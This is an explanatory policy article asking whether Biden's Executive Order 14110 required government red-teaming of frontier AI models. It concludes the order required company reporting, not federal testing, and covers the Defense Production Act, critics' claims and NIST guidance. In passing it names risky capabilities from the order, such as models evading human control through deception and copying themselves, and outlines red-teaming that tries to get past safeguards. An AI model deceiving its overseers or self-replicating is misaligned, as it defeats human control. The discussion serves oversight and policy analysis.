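# Did Biden's Executive Order 14110 have the government red-team frontier AI models?

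## What the order required of companies and of the government

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The order assigned tasks to most of the federal government, on subjects as varied as visas, robocalls and housing discrimination. Its longest part, section 4, covered safety and security, and a few paragraphs in that section concerned frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

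The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers of frontier AI models to give the government the results of their own red-teaming, which means attacking a model in tests to find dangerous flaws. It also directed a standards agency to write guidelines for such tests. It did not require the government to red-team the models itself, although some people say it did. Developers did not have to hand over a model for the government to test or get the government's consent before releasing one.

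Red-teaming comes from security work, where a "red team" plays the attacker against its own side's defenses. With a language model, the team might try to get it to give instructions for a weapon or write working malware. The standards agency was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. To require the reports, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defense that also lets a president demand information from companies.

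The claim conflates four things. In company testing, a developer tests its own model or pays someone else to do it. A reporting requirement legally obliges a developer to give the government information, which can include the results of company testing. In government testing, federal staff or people working for them run the tests, so they need access to the model. Government approval means that a developer may not release a model until the government agrees. Any of these can exist without the others. For example, a factory may have to file its own emissions readings with a regulator who never visits and has no say over whether the factory opens.

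### What companies had already promised

In July 2023, before Biden signed the order, seven leading developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a set of voluntary commitments, as listed in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). In the first commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they pledged to red-team new models, both internally and with independent experts, for risks ranging from biological weapons and hacking to bias. Most of them already red-teamed internally, but the agreement by all seven to let outsiders test models before release was new, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. They also did not specify who would audit the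 technology or hold the companies to account, as the Associated Press pointed out in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

The White House then helped with a public test. In August 2023, 2,244 people at the hacker conference DEF CON tried to make language models from eight developers misbehave, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Three outside groups organised it. Alan Mislove (2023), an official in the White House science office, wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the office gave them technical help with the design. The companies provided their models voluntarily, and the testers were conference-goers, including community-college students.

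### The definitions

Section 3(d) of the order defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system. The testers often work together with developers and under controlled conditions. Dedicated teams using adversarial methods do this testing "most often", so the definition doesn't require an attacker. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy said this is broader than the usual security meaning and covers many kinds of test.

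The claim depends on who does the testing, and the definition of red-teaming in section 3(d) leaves that open. Its phrase about collaborating with developers fits an outside tester better than a developer's own staff, but that tester could be a federal laboratory or a contractor, so only the clauses that use the term can settle the question.

Section 3(k) defines the models at issue. A dual-use foundation model is a model with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. Its developer has trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns by predicting parts of the data, without human labels). And it performs very well, or could with easy changes perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives examples:

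- helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks, by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

Safeguards don't exempt a model from the definition. If a model could help someone make a pathogen once its refusals are removed, it counts even if the released version always refuses.

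### Guidelines from NIST, reports from companies

Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to establish guidelines "to enable developers of AI" to "conduct AI red-teaming tests". NIST also had to work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to help make testing environments available. The clause did not require NIST to test any models itself or require developers to follow the guidelines.

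The duties on companies are in section 4.2(a). Within 90 days, by 28 January 2024, the Secretary of Commerce had to require companies that were developing dual-use foundation models, or showing an intent to, to supply information "on an ongoing basis". It had to cover:

- (A) any current or planned work on training, developing or producing such models, and how the company protects the training process against sophisticated attackers;
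- (B) who owns and who holds the model weights, and how the company guards them;
- (C) how the model performed in red-team testing based on NIST's guidance, and what the company has done to meet safety objectives, such as fixing what the tests turned up.

The weights mentioned in item (B) are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it. The order required companies to report on the custody of the weights but did not require them to give the government a copy.

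NIST's guidance didn't exist yet, so item (C) came with a stopgap. Until it did, companies had to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" in four areas:

- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
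- self-replication or propagation, meaning a model that copies itself or spreads.

This list is close to the one in the July White House commitments, but it omits bias and discrimination, as well as chemical and radiological risks. The item about "real or virtual events" is unclear on its own and might suggest election propaganda. The corresponding item in the commitments covers system interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems, so the drafters probably meant a model that acts on the world through other software.

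### Which models counted

It is hard to judge whether a model poses a "serious risk" before a company has finished it, so section 4.2(b) set a temporary threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. The Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date. Until the Secretary defined them, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences, such as DNA.

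The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This applied to clusters housed in one data center, with fast internal links and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second for AI training. At exactly that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or just under 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so in practice it would take longer.

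In the spring of 2024, before NIST's deadline, a developer that had trained a general-purpose language model with 2×10^26 operations, twice the threshold, would have had to report to the government on its training plans, security, custody of the model's weights, and red-teaming. If it had tested the model for hacking and for help with biological weapons, but not for self-replication, it would have had to hand over the biological and cyber results and describe its safety measures. It would have had no self-replication results to report.

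Developer B trained its model with 5×10^25 operations, half the threshold, so it did not have to report anything about that model. This would have been true even if B's own tests had shown that the model gave a novice real help with a pathogen. B would have had to report if it had trained the model mainly on biological sequences, since 5×10^25 is five hundred times the limit for such models, or if it was planning a successor above 10^26. It might also have had to report its computing cluster. Neither A nor B had to give federal employees access to its model.

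The definition in section 3(k) leaves some doubt about A. Covington, a law firm that summarised the order in the week of its signing, read the compute threshold as a condition in addition to "serious risk". On that reading, A could have argued that its model was large but harmless. But the interim rule covers "any model" above the threshold, which leaves little room for that argument.

By late 2026 the order's threshold of 10^26 operations looked high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, says that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes the later stage of training by reinforcement learning, as LessWrong user backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder,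 concluded that a rule that looks only at 10^26 can miss capable models. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 instead, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This would have been easy to fix under the order, which let Commerce change the threshold. Covington warned clients in 2023 that the range of models covered might grow.

### Whether companies had to test at all

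Before NIST issued its guidance, the order fairly clearly did not require companies to red-team their models. Its interim reporting rule covered testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had conducted none had no results to report.

The clause for the period after NIST issues its guidance is less clear. It requires companies to report how "any developed dual-use foundation model" performed in relevant red-team tests that follow the guidance. The word "any" now modifies the model instead of the testing. Covington wrote without qualification that the order "requires red-teaming", and that reading has some support. A company that must report how each of its models did in a NIST-style test can't comply without running one. The clause also omits the words "that the company has conducted", which appear in the next sentence of the order.

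However, section 4.2(a) only requires companies to "provide" information, reports or records. The clause spells out the reporting in detail, so it would be odd for it to leave a duty to run dangerous-capability tests implied. In *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, written for the legal site Lawfare, Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) read the clause as a duty to report the results of any red-team tests that had taken place. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also listed the clause under reporting. Even Covington's breakdown of the clause lists only information that companies must supply.

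The reading that the order required only reporting seems better than Covington's, but not by enough to call Covington's a mistake. Commerce could have settled the matter in a regulation. Both readings concern testing by companies. Under Covington's, developers had to red-team their own models and tell the government what they found.

### The best case for the claim

Other sections of the order better support the claim that it had the government red-team frontier models. Section 2(a) made it policy that AI must be safe and secure, which "requires robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" and ways to test systems "before they are put to use". Section 4.1(b) gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan its own AI evaluation tools and testbeds (facilities for rigorous, repeatable testing) and, if funds were available, to carry out the plan. At a minimum, the tools had to check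 whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. Section 4.4(a)(i) gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The department was to consult experts from the Energy Department, private laboratories, academia and outside evaluators "to evaluate AI model capabilities to present CBRN threats".

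The president wanted models tested before use, one department was building the testing equipment, and another was evaluating what models could do in the most dangerous fields. People therefore had some basis for thinking that the government meant to test frontier models.

The order did not give agencies access to companies' unreleased models. The principles in section 2 guided agencies in carrying out the order's other tasks and put no duty on companies. The Energy Department could build a test of nuclear-weapons knowledge and examine models already open to the public, but it would need a developer's permission to run the test on an unreleased model. Section 4.1(b) had the department "consult with private AI laboratories", as appropriate, and a laboratory could decline. Homeland Security would also have needed permission to test unreleased models. Its evaluation was to end in a report to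 the president with recommendations for overseeing models, including "requirements for safety evaluations", which suggests that Biden did not think the order already imposed such requirements.

The gap also reflects the limits of an executive order, which directs the executive branch. To put a duty on a private company, a president needs a power that comes from Congress or the Constitution, and section 13(b) required agencies to carry out this order "consistent with applicable law". Section 4.2(a) cites the DPA for the companies' reports, and section 4.2(e) cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for rules on cloud providers with foreign customers. Sections 4.1(b) and 4.4(a) cite no statute that would apply to a developer.

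The order mentions testing in several other places. The closest to red-teaming is section 10.1(b)(viii), on agencies' own use of AI. It had the White House budget office recommend to agencies "external testing for AI, including AI red-teaming for generative AI", and independent evaluation of vendors' claims about their products. An agency that followed this advice might well test a commercial model, but it would do so as a customer, and a developer that refused would risk losing the sale.

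The order mentions pre-market checks only in section 8(b)(ii), which told the Department of Health and Human Services to develop a strategy for judging the quality of AI in health care, including the infrastructure needed for "pre-market assessment" of such tools. That strategy was for medical products, not frontier models in general. Sections 4.3(b) and 4.4(b)(iv) also call for testing, but not of AI models. The first has agencies use AI to find vulnerabilities in government software, and the second has Homeland Security stress-test the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. The order does not mention the US AI Safety Institute, which later tested models under voluntary agreements.

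### The power behind the reports

Title I of the DPA, its best-known part, lets a president move a contract to the front of a manufacturer's queue. Title III covers loans and grants for critical production, and Title VII includes a power to gather information from private entities, according to Lawfare's summary. Biden's order cites the DPA without naming a provision. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identified section 705, in Title VII, as the main provision the order used. Covington had already pointed to the same section, which is codified at 50 U.S.C. 4555.

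Subsection (a) of the U.S. Code section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* gives the president broad power to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president may require reports and the keeping of records, inspect a person's books, records, "premises or property", and take sworn testimony. Anyone who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Under subsection (d), the government must keep the information confidential if the company asks, unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. Red-team results obtained this way would therefore not normally become public.

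It would be a stretch to read the power to inspect "premises or property" as letting the government test models, on the theory that a model is property and testing it is a form of inspection. The inspection power exists to help enforce and administer the act, and the other powers listed with it are the kind an auditor would use. The Institute for Law & AI found that Commerce has mostly used section 705 to survey defense-related industries, and that the last such survey on AI was in 1994. Each survey covered a single point in time, so even a demand for reports on an "ongoing basis" was unusual, and Republican officials and some industry groups soon questioned its legality.

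Section 4.2(a)(i) of Biden's order used only the power in 50 U.S.C. 4555(a) to demand "information, reports, or records". The statute also allows inspection, but section 4.2 does not mention it.

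## How officials, reporters and critics described the order, October 2023 to March 2024

### What the White House said

The White House gave reporters a fact sheet before Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and several of the first news stories drew on it. The fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), correctly describes the main duty. Developers of models that pose a serious risk must tell the government when they train one and hand over their red-team results. This duty requires companies to report their testing but gives federal staff no part in the tests.

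Other passages were less precise. The White House wrote that companies must share the results of "all" red-team tests, but the order's interim rule covered only four areas, such as biological weapons and hacking. The White House also wrote that NIST would set standards for red-team testing "to ensure safety before public release". The order asked NIST for guidelines and did not require developers to follow them, but a reader could easily take this wording to mean that every model had to pass a test. Section 4.2(a) doesn't mention release, so a developer could have reported alarming results and released the model the same day without breaching the order.

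Biden went further at the signing ceremony, saying he would use the Defense Production Act to make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used", according to the White House transcript, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023). Taken literally, this is close to requiring government approval, since somebody would have to judge the proof and be able to reject it. But when Biden explained what he meant, he mostly described reporting requirements. Companies had to tell the government about the large systems they were developing and share "rigorous independent test results".

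The order contains no approval step and no provision for independent tests. A company's own employees could do all of the red-teaming it reported. The July commitments included independent testing, but they were voluntary. Biden also said he would direct the Energy Department to make sure AI systems didn't pose chemical, biological or nuclear risks, but the order only had the department develop tools for evaluating such risks.

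Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, came closer than Biden to saying that the government would red-team models itself. He told NPR (2023) that companies "can't grade their own homework" and that the federal government would have resources "to pressure test" and to make sure that companies "are doing good testing".

"Pressure test" has no object in that sentence, so Zients could have meant government testing of the models or government checks on the companies' own tests. The order did not impose government testing on developers, but it did make checks possible, because officials who receive a report can assess how good the tests were. The second reading better fits the end of his sentence. It also fits what NPR's reporter, Deepa Shivaram, had just told listeners, that the government would provide "some oversight of that red teaming process", though listeners could easily have understood Zients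 to mean the first.

### What reporters wrote

NPR's written stories reported that the government would test AI systems. *Biden plans to step up government oversight of AI*, published before Biden spoke, cited Zients in reporting that Biden would set up a system for federal "pressure tests" of major systems. NPR's evening update removed Zients's name and the quotation marks from that sentence and reported "a system for federal tests of major systems" as fact. Further down, both versions gave a different account, explaining that companies did their own red-teaming and would now have to share the results of tests on high-risk products.

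ABC News made a different mistake. In *Biden executive order imposes new rules for AI*, Zahn (2023) wrote that the government "could force a company" to improve or abandon a product if a safety test returned worrying results. This would be an even stronger power than government approval, because officials could stop a project during development. Section 4.2(a) gives the government no such power. Under the DPA, a company that willfully withheld the required information would commit a crime, but the order attached no penalty to bad results. Zahn also quoted Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, who thought the order lacked "an enforcement and implementation mechanism", which is hard to reconcile with a power to shut projects down.

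The Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) cites the analyst Michael Klare, who argued that unsatisfactory red-team results might deter big customers such as the Defense Department from buying a company's models. That would be the customer's decision, and the company could still sell to others.

A milder and more common error was to write that companies had to run tests. Zahn wrote this, and Defense One's *Agencies get marching orders as White House issues AI-safety directive* (2023) reported that the order "requires red-team testing of AI software for safety" and that NIST would draft "requirements". Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* described the reporting duty accurately but added that NIST would set the tests that companies "must undertake" before release. These statements are more defensible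 than those from ABC and NPR, and Covington's lawyers read the order the same way. All of these accounts describe the companies, not the government, as doing the testing.

On the day of the signing, Axios' *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data* accurately reported that companies would have to notify the government when training high-risk models and share their red-team results. It also quoted a senior official's assurance that the provision would not restrict or remove any AI tool already on the market. But Axios wrote that companies had to share the results before making a model public, a deadline that isn't in section 4.2(a).

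Think tanks also relied on the fact sheet. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* quoted the fact sheet's sentence on reporting as if it came from the order. Supportive experts at the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2023), stated the reporting duty correctly but predicted that the order would "ensure that the most powerful AI systems are rigorously tested". Reporting might encourage rigorous testing but can't ensure it, particularly when the interim rule required nothing of a company that hadn't tested.

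### How critics described the duty

The first critics mostly attacked the order as regulation and did not say that the government would run tests. NetChoice, a technology trade association, called it a "red tape wishlist". The libertarian magazine Reason used the phrase in its headline, *Biden Issues 'A.I. Red Tape Wishlist'*, and called the order "federal central planning for artificial intelligence". R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* was just as hostile, but it stated the duty correctly by quoting the fact sheet, and noted that developers already red-teamed regularly.

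At a House hearing in December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, said that the DPA provision "moves us into a permission based approval process", according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Saif Khan, an adviser at the Commerce Department, which had to carry out the provision, answered that the department did not see it as an approval process and that it was "really just an information gathering exercise". Khan's description matches section 4.2(a) but is hard to reconcile with Biden's promise at the signing six weeks earlier to make companies prove that their systems were safe.

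The plainest statement of the false claim came on 21 March 2024, at a House subcommittee hearing on the order. Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, testified that the order used the DPA to make developers of high-risk AI notify the government and "submit to government-run red teaming" (hearing transcript, House Oversight Committee, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). Unlike Zients's statement, hers clearly means that the government runs the red-teaming and that developers must submit to it.

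Huddleston's prepared statement has nearly the same words, so the remark was not a slip of the tongue. *White House Overreach on AI* (Huddleston, 2024) supports the sentence with a footnote to an article by Gary Schmitt for the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, rather than to a clause of the order. The copy of her testimony on Cato's website has the same sentence and no correction.

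Nobody at the hearing corrected her either, although the subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, had already described the provision better. Mace, a South Carolina Republican who firmly opposed it, said in her opening statement that it made developers hand over sensitive data, "like testing results", to the Commerce Department. She was less careful later. According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, she told the witnesses that firms had to share their secrets "on a daily basis", where the order's wording is "on an ongoing basis", and asked whether they should have to turn over all their test data, "even those concerning politics or religion". Both remarks were still about reporting. The committee also referred to reporting in the title of its summary, *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*.

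Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, whom the Democrats had invited, defended the order on the panel, but she too conflated its reporting requirement with its testbeds. She said there were no binding requirements "unless the DPA is used for the test bed". The order used the DPA to require reports from companies, not for testbeds, which no developer had to use.

The table compares the main descriptions with the order.

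| Speaker | What they said | What the order contained |
|---|---|---|
| White House fact sheet, October 2023 | Companies must share results of "all" red-team tests | Reports on company testing, at first in four areas |
| Biden, in the White House transcript, October 2023 | Companies must "prove" systems safe and share "independent" results | Reports only, with no approval step and no demand for independent tests |
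| Zients, to NPR, October 2023 | Federal resources will "pressure test" | Federal evaluation tools, but no access to unreleased models |
| Zahn, for ABC News, October 2023 | Government "could force a company" to change or drop a product | No such power |
| Khan, quoted by Axios, December 2023 | "information gathering exercise" | The same |
| Mace, in the House Oversight Committee transcript, March 2024 | Developers hand over data "like testing results" | The same |
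| Huddleston, in the House Oversight Committee transcript, March 2024 | Developers "submit to government-run red teaming" | No government testing of developers' models |

The accuracy of a description didn't depend on the speaker's politics. Biden and Huddleston both made the order sound stronger than it was. Biden presented it as the most significant action any government had taken on AI safety, while Huddleston argued that the president had taken powers that belonged to Congress. Compulsory federal testing would have supported either claim better than a duty to file reports. Nothing in Huddleston's testimony suggests that she got the idea of federal testing from Biden, Zients or the press.

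### Whether the DPA allowed even the reports

The critics' main legal argument, that the DPA did not authorize section 4.2 even if it only made companies report, did not depend on the false claim. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, made the argument in the most detail. *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024) fairly summarizes the clause, describing companies as reporting on how their models performed in "government-established" red-team testing.

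Speaking at the hearing, Chilson gave three reasons why the act did not support the provision:

- The DPA deals with threats to the ability of American industry to supply what national defense needs. There was no such threat in AI, where the United States led the world and, in the order's own words, capabilities were advancing at "rapid speed".
- Section 4.2 would not increase the production of AI even if there were a shortage. All it would produce was sensitive information for the government.
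- The president could not use the act to get ahead of Congress, which was already considering AI bills.

In his written version, Chilson added that the DPA is an emergency power and that Biden had not identified an emergency or said when it would end. He noted that Congress has usually handled many of the harms listed in the order, such as fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, by passing laws. He accepted that the order also named threats to national security, including biotechnology and cyberattacks, but argued that the DPA covers only one kind of security risk, a failure of supply.

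Twenty Republican-led states had taken a similar position in a February 2024 letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes, who led the effort, argued in a press release that the DPA lets a president order the production of materials for military defense, but not supervise the development of a new technology. The attorneys general objected to a federal "gatekeeping function" and to "mandatory testing and reporting requirements". They seem to have read the testing provisions as Covington did, since their letter, as Chilson quoted it, described companies conducting the tests and reporting the results to the government.

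The argument about production is strong against the parts of the DPA that deal with contracts and factories. It is weaker against section 705, the power to obtain information, which Chilson himself thought the most relevant provision. One would expect such a power to yield documents, so it isn't much of an objection that section 4.2 yielded nothing else.

Chilson had a better point about what the information was for. Section 705 covers information needed to enforce or administer the DPA, and he observed that the government has mostly used it to learn where the country needs more productive capacity. Biden's order did not connect the AI reports to any such program. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, was still making this objection in January 2025, when it wrote that the order's disclosure rules "lack a connection to the DPA’s traditional goals" of boosting production, stockpiling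 or buying goods.

The administration's best answer is the act's definition of "national defense". Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, written for the law firm's clients, explained that the definition covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production. A model that could help someone attack a power grid plausibly falls within it. The firm left open whether that was enough to support compulsory disclosures, and the question looks less clear-cut than the critics at the hearing suggested.

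Those critics also got some of the history wrong. Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether the government had ever used the DPA to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. "Not that I am aware of", replied Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript, and Chilson knew of no case before Biden's order. But Commerce had done so through its surveys under section 705, including the one on AI in 1994, and Chilson's written testimony mentions such surveys. The continuing duty to report was new, as was a purpose that had more to do with safety than with supply.

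Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied to Chilson that Congress had left a gap. He counted 31 laws passed by the sitting Congress, half of them to name post offices, and said none of the AI bills Chilson had mentioned was likely to pass. The White House had therefore "actually done what Congress ought to do". Turner Lee agreed that the president had turned to the DPA because Congress hadn't acted. She called the order preparation, not overreach, and pointed out that the DPA applied to only a few of its provisions. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, answered that slowness in Congress doesn't give a president the right to legislate. Timmons had the stronger legal argument, because Connolly gave a good reason for a president to want to act but didn't identify a legal power to do so.

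The administration defended the order by citing national security and how little it was asking for. *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order*, a Politico article by Chatterjee and Bordelon (2024), quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, as saying that Biden had used the DPA "because there is — no kidding — a national security concern". A Commerce spokesperson told Politico that the reporting requirement was an "information-gathering exercise" covering "a limited set of advanced models", much as Khan had told Congress.

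This modest account was also the easiest to defend in court, because a power to demand information can support a demand for test results. That power would be a poor basis for making companies prove that their models were safe, as Biden had described the order, or submit to federal red-teaming, as Huddleston had. If either description had been accurate, the critics would have had a much stronger case.

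Critics also had practical objections to the reporting requirement. Mace asked how Commerce would protect the secrets it collected when hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. She cited a warning from John Villasenor of Brookings that the information could become a "target list" for foreign adversaries. Chilson told the House Oversight Committee that some companies might keep their models below the computing threshold to avoid reporting. Morrison Foerster expected the same, and compared it to Nvidia designing chips that fell just under American export limits.

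Before the first deadlines at the end of January 2024, opponents were looking for ways to stop the reporting. Carl Szabo, NetChoice's general counsel, told Chatterjee and Bordelon that the order was "a clear violation of executive authority" and that he expected a swift rebuke from the courts once someone challenged it. Americans for Prosperity, a group the Koch brothers founded, had sued Commerce and NIST for records on AI and the DPA. Aides to Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, said his office was exploring ways to hobble the order by changing the DPA, which was due for renewal in 2025.

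## What agencies did with the reporting and guideline duties, January 2024 to January 2025

### The survey

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls and surveys industries that matter to defense. It wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the survey had collected the information section 4.2(a) called for, including the results of company testing.

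BIS did not name the companies or publish their answers, which the Defense Production Act (DPA) protects. Some companies evidently replied, because BIS later made arrangements for those that had "already submitted complete information". Without the answers, outsiders can't tell how much the government learned about dangerous capabilities. It may have learned more about plans than about test results, because eight months after the survey, BIS still believed that the order's threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

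### The proposed rule

The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey couldn't provide. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation that would have required regular reports. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the January survey as a "pilot".

The rule would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States. Universities and nonprofits counted too. A person or organization had to report if it did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

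- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and internal links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

BIS kept the order's figures for operations but tripled its figure for network speed. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. The first trigger covered "any AI model training run" above its operations threshold, so a developer could not have skipped the notification by arguing that its model was harmless.

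According to the Federal Register, reporting would have worked like this:

1. Each quarter, the developer emails BIS to say what it is doing above the thresholds and what it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends questions, and the developer has 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the developer has 14 days to correct it. If BIS wants something clarified, the developer has seven days, though it can ask for more.
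4. A developer with nothing further to report confirms this every quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row it can stop.

For example, if the rule had been in force in 2025, a company planning to start a large training run that September would have had to tell BIS by 15 April. BIS would then have sent it questions about a model that did not yet exist. Companies that had completed the survey would have had to report only what had changed since.

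BIS's questions had to cover the subjects in section 4.2(a). Under the proposed text, companies would report each finished model's results "in relevant AI red-team testing" and any measures "the company has taken to meet safety objectives". In its explanation of the rule, BIS described these results as coming from "any red-team testing that the company has conducted". This supports the view that companies had to report tests but did not have to run them, although BIS did not include the clearer phrase in the regulation itself.

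BIS could also have asked about other matters, including anything relevant to a model's safety and reliability. But the proposal only provided for BIS to ask questions and developers to answer them. It did not require a developer to give BIS access to a model or a copy of its weights, and it gave federal staff no part in the testing.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated that complying would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. It promised to treat their submissions as confidential under the DPA and asked the public how it should collect and store this sensitive material.

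The proposal also contained an answer to critics such as Chilson, who had complained that the AI reports had nothing to do with the DPA's purpose of keeping defense industries supplied. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI and would need to build dual-use foundation models into their products. It said the government therefore had to know whether American companies were producing enough suitable models, and whether those models were reliable and secure. The argument is reasonable for questions about reliability but more strained for those about biological weapons, where BIS said the results would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counter the danger.

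### What commenters wanted changed

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, supported the rule. In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), it called the reports "a valuable step" towards better oversight but suggested three changes to the clause on red-teaming.

METR wanted the clause to refer to the draft guidelines that NIST had published in July. The order had tied the reports to NIST's guidance, which BIS's text did not mention. METR also wanted the proposed regulation to include the order's list of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons and self-replication, which BIS had included only in its explanation. Finally, METR proposed correcting BIS's reference to measures "to improve performance on these red-team tests", because a higher score is worse on a test of how well a model helps someone make a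 weapon.

METR also listed results that BIS could request from companies, including scores on 40 professional-level hacking challenges and studies comparing how well people plan biological-weapons tasks with and without a model's help. It suggested asking companies how much their employees expected AI progress to speed up over the next year. METR had tested several models with their developers before release, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it did not ask BIS to run tests.

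Business was less enthusiastic. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones.

BIS never finalized the rule. The policy tracker AGORA still listed the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal in mid-November 2024, and two months later Trump revoked the order it was meant to carry out. It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the proposal, but the quarterly reports never became a legal duty. The January survey is the only collection of red-team results under the order that BIS described publicly.

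### NIST's guidelines

NIST met its deadline, at least with a draft. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* describes the five products the agency issued on 26 July 2024, the 270th day after the order. Three were final versions of earlier drafts: a guide to 12 risks of generative AI with just over 200 suggested actions, advice on secure software development, and a plan for international work on AI standards. The fourth was Dioptra, free software for measuring how much an attack degrades an AI system's performance. A federal agency could use Dioptra to check a developer's claims, but only if it had access to the system.

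The fifth, and the most relevant to frontier models, was the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as NIST AI 800-1. The institute was a new body inside NIST. The draft covers people deliberately using a model to cause harm, leaving bias and factual errors to other guidance, and is mainly for a model's initial developer. NIST described its contents as "voluntary best practices".

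Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help criminals break into computer networks. Under the draft, before training the model, it would describe who might misuse it and how, and estimate its abilities from those of similar existing models. It would also decide what level of risk was unacceptable. If thieves could use the model's weights dangerously, the developer would delay developing the model until it could protect the weights.

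After building the model, the developer would measure its hacking ability, perhaps with inexpensive automated tests first and more realistic ones if the results were concerning. A red team would then try to get past the safeguards. The developer would release the model only if the remaining risk was within the limit it had set, then watch for misuse and publish regular reports on its methods and results.

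The advice on red-teaming went well beyond what the order required. The institute recommended "external experts that are meaningfully independent from the model developer" with no incentive to fail. It said the developer should compare the team's skills, time and resources with those of a real attacker and make up for any shortfall, such as by giving the team extra access to the model. The experts could be academics or a private firm, and the draft did not call for government testers.

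The institute received comments from more than 70 experts and released a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes. The second draft added appendices on evaluation methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks, and gave more advice to developers who release their weights openly. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with other tools.

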